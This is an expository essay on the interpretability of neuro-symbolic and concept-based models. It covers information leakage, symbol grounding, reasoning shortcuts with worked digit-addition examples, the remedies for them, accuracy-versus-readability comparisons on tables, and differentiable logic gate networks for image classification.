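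*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) draws a different conclusion from such cases. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, because experts can't foresee and label everything that matters. A model without leakage will then be inaccurate, and few people will use it. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that when the list is incomplete, claims that leakage harms interpretability are unfalsifiable, because researchers have no agreed way to measure interpretability and even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions.

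Espinosa Zarlenga's main example is a model that identifies 200 species of birds using 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed values. An additional training objective penalises wrong answers when the model receives the true concepts. The model identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage. It predicted the concepts almost as well, and its accuracy improved when it received corrections. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, about the same as two training runs of the model without leakage, which shared 4.5.

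The gain in accuracy is large, but the comparison of weights doesn't show that the models are equally transparent. The extra correct answers must come mostly from information outside the 22 concepts, and 500 smaller weights can together outweigh five large ones. We can also test the claim of harm once we define transparency. If it means that a person can follow how a model reaches its answer, we can show people the displayed concepts and weights and ask them which species the model will choose. They can calculate this from 22 numbers for the model without leakage, even when that model is wrong, but they need another 500 unnamed numbers for the other model. Espinosa Zarlenga is right that 22 concepts can't fully explain why a bird belongs to a species, but they can fully determine which species a model chooses.

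He also replies that partial explanations are still useful, and that a user choosing between two of them should prefer the more accurate model. This is reasonable advice for identifying birds. In the cancer example, a doctor might prefer a less accurate model whose "grade" reflects only grade, particularly if she already knows from other tests whether the cancer has spread.

### When correcting a concept makes the answer worse

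Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model meets two conditions. It has to retain the information about the answer that the concepts lack, and it has to keep the information about each concept in the part that a person changes when correcting that concept. A few months later, he and other researchers proved that corrections can still increase the error by any amount, even when a model meets the second condition exactly and the first as closely as one likes (Verghese, Soelistyo et al., 2026, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*).

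Correcting a concept can make h's answer worse, because h learns from concepts and unnamed values that occur together, including the network's mistakes. Suppose the network often misses black wings in shaded photographs, and an unnamed value records the shade. Then h may learn that "no black wings" in the shade often means a black-winged species. If an expert corrects the wings but the value for shade stays the same, h receives a combination that was rare in training.

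Verghese and colleagues tested the effect of correcting concepts one at a time on bird photographs, using 80 different sets of 50 concepts and 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training objective, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average error. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average error at some point rose above its level before any corrections. A new objective that penalises such increases lowered this share to 51.4%, with almost no change in accuracy.

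The increases were mostly small. At the worst point in an order, the training error was 0.0054 higher on average with the earlier objective and 0.0004 higher with the new one added. Still, these intermediate stages matter because an expert is more likely to correct three concepts than all 50.

Partial corrections can also do harm in a purely logical system. Suppose a network classifies an image of 1 as 2 and an image of 4 as 3. The program adds them and gets 5, which is correct. If a person corrects only the first digit, the program gets 1 + 3 = 4, which is wrong. But unlike in a model with leakage, correcting every fact guarantees the right answer if the rules are correct and the set of facts is complete.

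### Finding out which part failed

An explicit list of facts still helps after something goes wrong. If the car hits a pedestrian, investigators can check what the network passed to the program. If `pedestrian` was missing, the fault lies in perception. If it was present and the car did not stop, the fault lies in the rules or in the machinery that carries out the decision. Marra and colleagues count this as an advantage because people can correct the mistake and use the correction to train the network further. Cunnington and colleagues could trace NSIL's extra errors on clothing images to its network in the same way.

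This kind of diagnosis needs someone who knows what was in front of the car, and nobody compares the facts with the road while the car is driving. Leakage can also mislead investigators, because a fact may look correct and still carry hidden information that affected the decision. The car may also hit a fallen tree even though every fact and rule is correct, because the vocabulary has no predicate for obstacles.

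Diagnosis also helps more with some faults than with others. An engineer can add a missing rule as easily as the safety officer did in the warehouse. But if the network missed a pedestrian in a dark coat, the engineer learns only which part to retrain.

### Looking inside the perception network

Marra and colleagues suggest examining the network itself. One option is to train a replacement model that imitates the network and is easier to understand, though this would only be a post hoc explanation in Lipton's terms. Another is to look for circuits, which are groups of connected units that together carry out a particular computation.

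A circuit is part of the model that runs, so understanding it could provide some of the missing explanation. An analysis might show that a pedestrian detector relies heavily on the stripes of a zebra crossing. Engineers would then know to test it on people who cross elsewhere. But describing how a network recognises pedestrians doesn't define a pedestrian, so engineers still couldn't make the guarantee about the road.

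Leakage affects this work too. Espinosa Zarlenga compares concept models with sparse autoencoders, which are tools for finding features in a language model's internal values that each respond to a single concept. Researchers in that field accept that information will mix, and they try to locate the mixed information rather than remove it. Other researchers train networks with few connections so that their circuits are easier to find, though these networks usually perform somewhat worse.

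If circuit analysis became reliable, it would also weaken the case for adding rules, because people could apply it to a network that goes straight from images to driving decisions. With rules, the analyst would still have less to explain, only how the network detects pedestrians and red lights, because the rules would determine how the car responds to them.

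## Do the symbols mean what their names say?

The rule `stop(X) :- pedestrian(X)` is easy to understand because it contains the word "pedestrian", but the computer doesn't use the word's meaning. If an engineer replaced "pedestrian" with `q17` in both the rule and the network's list of outputs, the car would behave exactly as before, but nobody could tell from the program what makes it stop.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about misleading names in his 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. If a researcher calls part of a program `UNDERSTAND`, both the researcher and readers may believe that it understands something. McDermott suggested calling it `G0034` instead, to see whether anyone still believed this.

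In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could get a meaning. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more Chinese characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. A logic program that defines `grandparent` in terms of `parent` has the same problem, because nothing in the program connects `parent` to actual parents. That connection is the symbol's *grounding*. Harnad thought that the most basic symbols need a link to sensory input, and that neural networks could learn this link.

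*Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a 2022 post by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, uses this problem to argue against the supposed advantage of logical models. His example is a diagram of causes. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. The same diagram could describe his sleep. The season affects the temperature of his room and how much he exercises, both affect how well he sleeps, and his sleep affects how much work he does the next day. The mathematics is identical, so a reader can tell which situation the model describes only from the labels.

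Wentworth argues that interpreting a model means finding out what its parts correspond to in the world, which their labels don't establish. To know whether a symbol called `tree` tracks trees, someone has to check when it is active, just as they would for a unit in a neural network. He even sees an advantage in unlabelled networks, because they make it obvious that nobody knows what the parts mean.

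### Five unlabelled parts or 5,000

Without its names, the rule for `grandparent` becomes

```
p(X, Y) :- q(X, Z), q(Z, Y).
```

The rule could now be about a manager's manager or a station two stops down the line. But a reader still knows that `p` is two steps of `q`, and could learn more from the facts. For instance, if at most two people stand in relation `q` to any one person, `q` might mean "is a parent of".

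Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied to Wentworth that the number of parts matters. If one model solves a problem with five unlabelled parts and another needs 5,000, the first is clearly easier to interpret, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is. He suggested a weaker title for the post, "Logic / Probability / Etc. Systems can be giant inscrutable messes too".

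There is some evidence that people can work out the meaning of a very small program. In the 2018 experiments on family relations, many students correctly named the unlabelled target predicates, although some of them could still see the names `mother` and `father`.

Other replies under the post defended structure. One commenter pointed out that a model with a fixed method of inference can do only certain kinds of computation, while a neural network has few such limits. Researchers would consider it major progress to discover that a network was carrying out a known method of inference over a large set of unnamed variables. With an explicit model, they know the inference method from the start. The same is true of a logic program, in which an unnamed predicate can affect the answer only through the rules that mention it.

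A researcher who works on probabilistic programming, which expresses statistical models as computer programs, added that designers usually choose a space of possible programs with a meaningful structure. For example, a system that learns to draw handwritten characters might combine pen strokes, so a reader knows roughly what kind of thing each part must be. ILP users do something similar when they declare that `parent` may only connect persons. Byrnes accepted this for small models but doubted it would hold for a learned model of the whole world, which might be a billion times more complicated. The other researcher mentioned large symbolic systems that people can understand, such as the Unity game engine. However, people wrote that software and chose its names as they went along.

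These replies show that small ILP programs have an advantage, because there is less to decipher, but they don't show that a given name is correct. A wrong label on one of five parts can mislead a reader more than no label, because a reader who sees a label has no reason to look further.

### When something outside the system fixes the meaning

A database field often has a meaning that the learner can't change. Suppose clerks at a civil registry fill in a field called `date_of_birth` from birth certificates, following written instructions, and a passport office uses the same dates. If a rule learner produces a rule about people born before 1960, the condition gets its meaning from the registry's procedure. Anyone can check an entry against the certificate.

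This protection depends on the procedure. If clerks enter 1 January whenever they don't know the exact date, a rule about people born on 1 January may really be about people with missing documents.

In a perception network, by contrast, an engineer names one output `pedestrian` and another `red_light`, but training determines when each one is active. If people label pedestrians in the training images, those labels tie the `pedestrian` output to pedestrians, at least in similar images. Often nobody has labelled them, and the network learns only from the final decisions. The name then has an effect only through the rules in which it appears.

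*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews what can go wrong. A *reasoning shortcut* occurs when a system gives correct final answers that obey the rules but has attached its concepts to the wrong things. Unlike leakage, it doesn't require hidden information in the concept values, so even a network that passes on only "true" and "false" can learn one.

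### Sixty ways to read four digits

Consider a system that adds handwritten digits and has just two kinds of training example. An image of a 4 and an image of a 5 have the label 9, and an image of a 3 and an image of a 2 have the label 5. The network looks at each image separately and gives the same reading to all images of the same digit. Call its readings for images of 2, 3, 4 and 5 a, b, c and d. Training requires only that

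c + d = 9 and b + a = 5.

Each reading can be any digit from 0 to 9. Ten pairs add up to 9 and six pairs add up to 5, so 10 × 6 = 60 assignments fit the data perfectly, but only one is intended. Marconato and colleagues give an example of a wrong assignment, in which the network reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6.

Suppose we add examples in which a 4 and a 2 have the label 6. This gives c + a = 6, and c then determines the other readings: a = 6 − c, b = c − 1 and d = 9 − c. They are all valid digits only if c is between 1 and 6, so six assignments remain.

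| Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| **2** | **3** | **4** | **5** |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

The readings of 3 and 4 go up by one from each row to the next, and those of 2 and 5 go down by one. Every sum in the training data combines a reading that goes up with one that goes down, so the errors cancel out. Adding the example "5 and 3 give 8" wouldn't help, because it combines the readings in the same way and all six rows still fit. But "4 and 4 give 8" requires 4 to be read as 4, which is true only in the intended row.

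### Why more data of the same kind need not help

The general result uses the two functions from the first section. The network g turns an input x into facts, and the rules h turn the facts into an answer. Let g\* be the network we want, which always produces the correct facts. Marconato and colleagues show that, if the rules are correct, a network g fits the final answers as well as possible exactly when

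h(g(x)) = h(g\*(x))

for essentially every x that can occur. This equation compares only the answers. Suppose two different sets of facts, z and z′, lead to the same answer, so that h(z) = h(z′). We can then construct a wrong network that returns z′ whenever g\* would return z, and otherwise agrees with g\*. It satisfies the equation for every input. The correct network is therefore *non-identifiable*, which means that even unlimited data about final answers can't single it out.

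A million more images of a 4 next to a 5 would only repeat an equation that all 60 assignments already satisfy. New data help only if they include a combination for which a wrong assignment gives the wrong answer, and some tasks have no such combination.

The number of shortcuts can grow very quickly. If M different sets of facts lead to the same answer, a network can replace each of them with any of the M, which gives M^M possibilities. The facts `pedestrian` and `red_light` have four combinations, three of which make the car stop. That gives 3³ = 27 ways of assigning facts that always lead to the right decision, but 26 of them get the facts wrong. All 27 remain possible even if the training images include all four combinations.

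The argument assumes that the network is flexible enough to learn any assignment, and restricting it can remove most of the shortcuts. If a network reads each digit separately and the training data include every pair of digits, addition has no shortcuts. Two copies of the same digit sum to twice that digit, so these pairs determine how the network must read each digit. The rule "exactly one of two bits is 1" has 15 shortcuts for an unrestricted network. If the network reads each bit separately and by the same method, only one shortcut remains, which is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

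### From a red light to an ambulance

In the driving example, the network may learn to produce `red_light` for both red lights and pedestrians, and never produce `pedestrian`. The car still stops whenever it should. But if a passenger asks why it stopped for a woman crossing the road, the program's explanation will be that there was a red light, which is false even though it was validly derived from the network's output.

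This mistake is harder to find than a missed pedestrian. If the network had produced no fact, the car would have driven on, and testing its decisions would have revealed the problem. With the shortcut, every decision is correct in training and in any test that uses the same rules.

Now suppose a company installs the network in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency:

```
stop(X) :- pedestrian(X).
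stop(X) :- red_light(X), not emergency(X).
```

The ambulance is responding to an emergency and someone is crossing the road. The network outputs `red_light`, as it always has, but not `pedestrian`, so the first rule doesn't apply. The second doesn't apply because of the emergency, so the ambulance drives on. A proof that the ambulance stops whenever `pedestrian` is among the facts would still be correct.

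The shortcut can also spread when engineers train the system further. Marconato and colleagues describe adding a rule that the car must stop at stop signs. The network might then learn to treat stop signs as red lights too.

A shortcut does no harm if a system keeps the same rules and people care only about its decisions. Marconato and colleagues mention a simulated game in which an agent has to collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before it goes through a door. The agent may confuse the names of the two objects and still complete the task. The confusion becomes a problem when another task requires only the gem.

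### How often do networks learn the wrong concepts?

Addition is the most common test, and the systems described earlier did well on it. Meta_Abd and NSIL, trained without labels for individual digits, both misread fewer than 5% of the digits. Most of these were probably ordinary recognition errors, since sums of handwritten digits have no shortcuts when the data cover enough combinations.

It is harder to say how common shortcuts are in other tasks. Marconato and colleagues cite nine papers that found them in standard tests, but say it is difficult to estimate how often shortcuts occur in real applications. Measuring this requires images whose concepts people have labelled, and developers often train on final answers because they don't have such labels.

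Even with labels, a single measure may miss some errors. *Concept collapse*, for example, is 1 − p/m, where m is the number of concept values the network should use and p is the number it actually uses. A network that uses only eight of the ten digits scores 0.2, but one that swaps 3 and 5 scores 0, the same as a perfect network, even though it misreads every 3 and every 5.

Developers without concept labels can train several networks and compare the concepts they learn. If the networks give the same final answers but their concepts differ, at least one has learned a shortcut. Even if the concepts match, the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

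### What the remedies cost and what they achieve

**Concept labels.** The most direct remedy is to tell the network what some images show. In the digit example with 60 assignments, labelling one image of a 4 also determines how the network reads a 5, and labelling one image of a 3 determines how it reads a 2. This works because the network reads each digit separately. A network that looks at a whole scene might learn the correct concepts only for the combinations that people have labelled, and 20 yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations.

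Some methods need only a few labelled examples of each concept, called prototypes, and classify other images by their similarity to the prototypes. If the images of each concept form a separate cluster, these methods remove as many shortcuts as labelling every concept would. Vision-language models can also supply labels with little human effort, but they make mistakes even with basic concepts.

A network that must support several tasks has fewer ways to be wrong. Suppose the training data for the digits also state whether the first digit is greater than the second. Five of the ten pairs that add up to 9 have a first digit that isn't greater, and three of the six pairs that add up to 5 have a first digit that is. That leaves 5 × 3 = 15 assignments.

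Adding a product task works better. Four assignments give the correct sums and products for the two pairs in Marconato and colleagues' example, because swapping 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, changes neither. Marconato and colleagues write that only the intended assignment does. Adding comparisons as well rules out the other three. Each task needs its own labels, though, and it is often unclear which extra task would help.

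**Changing the rules** requires no new labels. In the driving example, an engineer could add a rule that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. If the network recognises green lights correctly, it can then no longer report a red light when someone walks in front of a car that has a green light. But this only works if the training images include such scenes and someone thinks of a suitable rule. For addition, any new rule would change what addition means.

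**Reconstruction.** A second network has to redraw the image from the first network's concepts. If the first network reads both 2 and 4 as 3, the concepts don't determine which digit to draw. This removes assignments that merge digits but not those that give each digit a different wrong name. In the example, 36 of the 60 assignments remain. Redrawing a street scene is far harder than redrawing a digit, because it contains many details that the concepts don't describe. Contrastive learning trains the network to give altered versions of the same image the same concepts and different images different ones. It has a similar effect to reconstruction and is easier to use, but it has no formal guarantee.

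**Uncertainty estimates** don't remove shortcuts, but they can help people notice them. One method, bears, trains five to ten networks to give correct answers while disagreeing about the concepts as much as possible. One network might treat pedestrians as red lights, and another might treat red lights as pedestrians. Their averaged predictions are then uncertain for both concepts but confident for green lights, which all the networks have to recognise in the same way. Developers can focus their labelling on the uncertain concepts.

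A single network often can't represent this kind of uncertainty. Suppose it detects a reason to stop but can't distinguish a pedestrian from a red light, so it gives each a probability of 0.5. Most systems treat the two as independent, so the probability that neither is present is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the car has a 25% chance of driving on. Training penalises this, so the network learns to give one of the concepts a high probability, whether or not it is the right one. A more recent method, NeSyDM, avoids the problem with a single network that can represent how concepts depend on each other.

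The table shows how each remedy affects the example with 60 assignments.

| Remedy | Extra cost | Assignments left |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 60 |
| Several networks that disagree | training five to ten networks | 60, with a warning |
| Reconstruction | a second network to redraw images | 36 |
| Comparison as a second task | one more label per pair | 15 |
| Label for one image of a 4 | one label | 6 |
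| Multiplication as a second task | one more label per pair | 4 |
| Multiplication and comparison | two more labels per pair | 1 |
| Labels for one image of a 4 and one of a 3 | two labels | 1 |

Two well-chosen labels are as effective here as two extra tasks. Knowing which labels to choose is harder in a real application.

### Checking for shortcuts before training

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) showed in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* how to search for shortcuts without training a network. They treat each kind of image as an unknown and each training condition as an equation, as in the digit example. A solver then lists every assignment that satisfies all the equations. If the intended assignment is the only one, the conditions fix the meaning of every symbol.

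A quick test for shortcuts is to swap two concepts and see whether all the conditions still hold. If they do, there is a shortcut, but there can also be one when every such swap breaks a condition. Suppose a network has to recognise the three phases of a simple traffic light, and the rules state only that green follows red, amber follows green and red follows amber. Swapping any two names breaks a rule. But if the network classifies red as green, green as amber and amber as red, every rule still holds. Takemura and colleagues prove this with the numbers 0, 1 and 2 in the same kind of cycle. A single label removes both shortcuts in that example.

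They also calculated how many labels it takes to find the intended assignment. If there are k shortcuts and r possible concept values, each label can have at most r different outcomes, so at least

log_r(k + 1)

labels are necessary, rounded up. In one of their examples, four images show the digits 0 to 3, and two equations require the outer pair and the inner pair each to add up to 3. Eight assignments fit if every image must have a different digit. Since log₄(8) = 1.5, at least two labels are necessary, and two are enough. For the earlier example with 60 assignments, log₁₀(60) is about 1.8, which also gives two.

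When the check finds shortcuts, a repair program adds one label at a time until only the intended assignment remains. It needs at most k steps but doesn't always find the smallest set of labels. Deciding whether a set of conditions is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Counting shortcuts and finding the smallest repair are also hard. Marconato and colleagues describe a tool, countrss, that estimates the number of shortcuts.

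Most of the theory in the April paper assumes that the network gives each kind of image a different concept. This excludes an important type of mistake, in which the network gives two kinds of image the same concept. MNIST-Half, a standard test with the digits 0 to 4, uses the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. It has no shortcuts under the assumption, but if the assumption is dropped, the network can read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 and still get every sum right. In the one other shortcut of this kind, it reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2. Takemura and colleagues' program can also search without the assumption, which is safer, because Marconato and colleagues report that networks often merge concepts.

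A successful check applies to the conditions, not to any particular network. A network must still learn to satisfy them, and it may misread images unlike its training data.

### When the system learns the rules as well

The analysis so far assumes that people supplied the correct rules. An ILP system has to learn them, which creates *joint reasoning shortcuts*, where the concepts, the rules or both are wrong but the answers are right. These can far outnumber ordinary shortcuts.

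Marconato and colleagues give the example of deciding whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data contain two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one, but never an even digit followed by an odd one. Suppose the network correctly outputs 1 for each odd digit and 0 for each even one. A learned rule that subtracts the second value from the first gives 0, 0 and 1 for the three training cases, all correct. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives −1 instead of 1. Concept labels would not have prevented this error, because the network already identified the concepts correctly.

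Some joint shortcuts are harmless. If a system uses `a` for odd digits and `b` for even ones, and its rules use the two symbols consistently, a person can rename them afterwards without changing any answer. Renaming works only if the system uses different symbols for different concepts, so it can't separate 6 from 8 when one symbol stands for both.

### Naming invented predicates

An invented predicate starts without a name, so its name can't mislead anyone until someone chooses one. How easily people can check whether that name fits depends on how the system defined the predicate.

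The predicate `new1` from the first section is defined entirely in terms of `father` and `mother`. If a language model suggests the name "ancestor", a reader can see that this is wrong, because the definition covers only one generation. "Parent" fits both rules, and it is as reliable as the names `father` and `mother`, which may come from a registry or from a perception network with its own shortcuts.

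A predicate that γILP invents from a cluster of image parts has no such definition. The vision-language model that names the cluster is given only examples, and the earlier test with triangles showed that several names can fit the same examples. To check a suggested name, researchers could ask a person who hasn't seen the cluster which new images the name fits, then compare the answers with the system's. Disagreement would show that the name is too broad, too narrow or wrong.

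Some concept bottleneck models use language and vision-language models to propose named concepts and connect them to a network's internal values, so nobody has to label images by hand. Marra and colleagues warn that such a system may inherit any mismatch between names and things from the models used to build it. In 2025, Stein and colleagues reported a related problem that they call symbol hallucination. When they asked language models to solve a task by naming concepts and writing a program that uses them, the models sometimes produced poorly grounded concepts and still reached high accuracy.

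Byrnes doubts that automatic naming will work for much larger models. He asks how anyone could put English labels on all the intuitions that the physicist Ed Witten uses when he thinks about mathematics. Some of these intuitions may have no short English description, and any single word would then leave out part of what the predicate does.

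## How much readability does accuracy cost?

Many engineers think of accuracy and readability as a trade, in which a model that people can follow must predict less well than one they can't. This belief combines three separate claims:

- Readable models are less accurate than the best unreadable ones.
- Models built from discrete parts, such as logical conditions, are readable.
- Readability costs about the same on every kind of data.

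Any of these can be false while the others are true. Researchers have tested readable models on tables, photographs, control tasks and computer code. In some tests, making the model readable had almost no drawback, while at the other extreme it took a thousand times as much computing power.

### Rudin's case for tables

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and readability always conflict. Her argument is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, usually tables with columns such as age or income. She writes that simple models often perform about as well on such data as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, once the data is properly prepared.

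Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. An algorithm called CORELS learned three rules that predict an arrest within two years for

1. men aged 18 to 20,
2. people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and
3. anyone with more than three earlier offences.

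For everyone else, the model predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that these rules are as accurate as COMPAS.

In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid measured an accuracy of 65.4% for COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, and 66.8% for a simple formula that used only age and the number of earlier convictions. A more flexible model with seven inputs reached 65.2%. The other columns probably add little information about who will be arrested, so a more complex model can't improve much on the formula. The example shows that a readable model can be as accurate as a complex one, but every method does poorly on this problem.

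Complexity can also reduce accuracy in practice. Rudin points out that people make typing errors when they fill in the COMPAS survey. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 73% of surveys with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 3% of surveys with three entries.

Another of her examples is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The records included repair notes and accounting records for cables from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. But because the researchers could read their models, they noticed errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from. Fixing these problems improved the predictions significantly, a benefit that a benchmark with a fixed dataset can't measure. The most accurate models they found were simple ones.

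Rudin also argues that if many different models fit a dataset almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be readable. This is plausible for noisy data, but it doesn't guarantee a readable model for any particular dataset.

She therefore proposes that, for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, nobody should use an unreadable model unless they can prove that no readable one has similar accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that this would probably rule out unreadable models almost entirely. It is very hard to prove that something doesn't exist, and a failed search for a readable model might only mean that nobody searched well enough.

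### Newer comparisons on tables

Generalised additive models are among the strongest readable competitors. They make predictions of the form

b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Each function depends on one column, so a person can draw it as a curve. To predict the risk that a nodule is malignant, for example, a doctor could read one number from the curve for its diameter and another from the curve for the patient's age, and add them. The basic version can't represent that diameter matters more for smokers, but some versions can because they add functions of two columns.

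Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning methods on 20 datasets in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*. They trained models 68,500 times to tune every method fairly, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data.

Older figures from Microsoft, which develops a well-known additive model, show that scores can be close, on a scale where random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. On census income data, the additive model and XGBoost, a popular method based on many decision trees, both scored 0.93, and logistic regression scored 0.91. On heart disease, the additive model scored 0.90 and XGBoost 0.85, though that dataset covers only about 300 patients.

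The developers of an additive model have an interest in good results, but other work broadly supports their findings. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. Gradient-boosted trees, such as XGBoost, generally do better than deep networks on tabular data. Networks have the advantage when datasets are very large and their features are poorly defined, which is consistent with Rudin's restriction to meaningful features.

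On many tables, the best unreadable models are still slightly more accurate than readable ones. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) summarises large comparisons that consistently rank collections of decision trees as the strongest general-purpose method. On small and medium-sized tables, the leader is now TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance for use on new tables.

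*XNNTab* (2025) instead trains a neural network and then separates its internal features into parts that people can describe. It did better than the readable models on nearly all its test datasets and tied with logistic regression on one. On one dataset it was slightly behind XGBoost and random forests, and on two others it matched every unreadable model in the main comparison.

Short rules lose more accuracy than additive curves. The smaller version of FLARE described earlier, for example, had an average F1 score several points lower than the full version's. So even on tabular data, the loss in accuracy depends on whether the reader wants a few rules, a set of curves or a long list of weighted conditions.

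### How to train a circuit

Images are a harder test for discrete models. Differentiable logic gate networks classify images with logic gates, the parts that make up a computer chip. Each gate takes two bits, each 0 or 1, and returns one bit. An AND gate returns 1 if both inputs are 1, and an XOR gate returns 1 if exactly one of them is. There are four pairs of inputs and two possible outputs for each pair, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates.

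Like the hard thresholds described earlier, gates change in jumps, which gives gradient descent no guidance. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022) introduced a way around this, which Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, extended to larger networks. It works as follows:

1. Thresholds turn the brightness values of an image into bits.
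2. During training, the system allows any value between 0 and 1 in place of a bit, and replaces each gate with a formula. For inputs a and b, AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. These formulas agree with the gates when the inputs are 0 or 1.
3. Each position in the network starts as a weighted mixture of all 16 gates, and training adjusts the weights.
4. After training, the system keeps only the gate with the largest weight at each position. The result is a fixed circuit.

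Suppose a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, and the weights at one position are 0.7 for AND, 0.2 for OR and 0.1 for XOR. The three formulas give 0.72, 0.98 and 0.26, so the output is 0.7 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.26, or about 0.73. If AND still has the largest weight when training ends, the position becomes an ordinary AND gate.

The circuit has a group of output gates for each class, such as "cat" or "truck", and picks the class whose group outputs the most 1s.

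The 2022 version connected its gates at random across the whole image. The 2024 version moves small trees of gates over the image, so that the same tree can detect a pattern anywhere. Petersen and colleagues also changed training so that each position begins as a gate that mostly passes on its first input, which stops information from fading in deep networks. Without this change, the accuracy of one of their circuits fell from 85.0% to 76.2%.

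The standard test is CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. These results are for finished circuits.

| Circuit | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Logic gates |
|---|---|---|
| Random connections (2022) | 62.14% | 5.12 million |
| Convolutional, small (2024) | 60.38% | 0.40 million |
| Convolutional, medium (2024) | 71.01% | 3.08 million |
| Convolutional, second largest (2024) | 84.99% | 28.9 million |
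| Convolutional, largest (2024) | 86.29% | 61.0 million |

The last step in the table more than doubles the number of gates to gain 1.3 percentage points of accuracy. But the circuits are efficient. Petersen and colleagues ran a version with 16 million gates and 80.17% accuracy on a configurable chip, where it classified an image in 24 billionths of a second.

### A discrete model that nobody can read

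The finished circuit contains no continuous numbers, and anyone could check a single gate. A person could even write it as a logic program. An XOR gate, for example, becomes two rules:

```
g9 :- g4, not g7.
g9 :- g7, not g4.
```

But at one gate per second, a person would need almost two years without a break to work out the circuit's answer for one image. The parts also have no usable meanings, since nobody chose `g4` to stand for an edge or a wheel, and the system picks the inputs to each tree largely at random. In Lipton's terms, the circuit is neither simulatable nor decomposable.

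Being discrete is hardly enough to make a model readable. Digital chips carry out every computation with logic gates, so an ordinary neural network running on one is also a very large circuit. A discrete form does make a model easier for a computer to check. Petersen and colleagues mention a related method that turns trained networks into logic circuits so that a computer can verify them efficiently.

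The same operations can produce readable models when the inputs have names and the model is small. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) trains networks of AND, OR and NOT on tables, including medical and industrial ones, and obtains readable if-then rules.

### Later circuits for images

Researchers have since made logic circuits smaller and more accurate. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (2026) reports 72.56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with about a third as many operations as the earlier tree-based circuit it compares against.

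Harder images remain a problem for circuits that learn from scratch. *From MNIST to ImageNet* (Brändle, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested randomly connected circuits on small photographs from up to 1,000 classes. With more than 100 classes, no circuit matched a small ordinary network. One likely reason is that each gate has only two inputs, so an output after six layers can depend on at most 2⁶ = 64 of the 9,216 input bits.

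Making the circuits wider also has limited benefits. *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that additional trees of gates tend to duplicate existing ones. The average difference between trees fell from 3.05 with 128 trees in the first layer to 1.86 with 512. The paper adds a second circuit that chooses which group of gates to use for each image. This raised accuracy from 10.6% to 13.4% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs with 200 classes. The paper acknowledges that logic gate networks are still less accurate than ordinary networks.

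The best result comes from copying an ordinary network. *ResoLUT* (Fojcik, Mikalauskas and colleagues, 2026) first trains a standard image network and then replaces its layers, one at a time, with lookup tables. Each table takes four input bits and stores an output for each of their 16 combinations. The system counts the tables' votes and adds the result to a running whole-number total passed from layer to layer. The resulting network reached 95.66% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.29% for the largest circuit from 2024, which Fojcik and colleagues still consider the strongest logic network trained from scratch.

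The running total matters because a single bit can't record a small correction. Converting a 32-layer network without the totals lowered accuracy by 15.8 points on a version of the test with 100 classes. But the totals don't need to be precise. In an eight-layer network, three bits per total (eight possible values) were enough after some further training.

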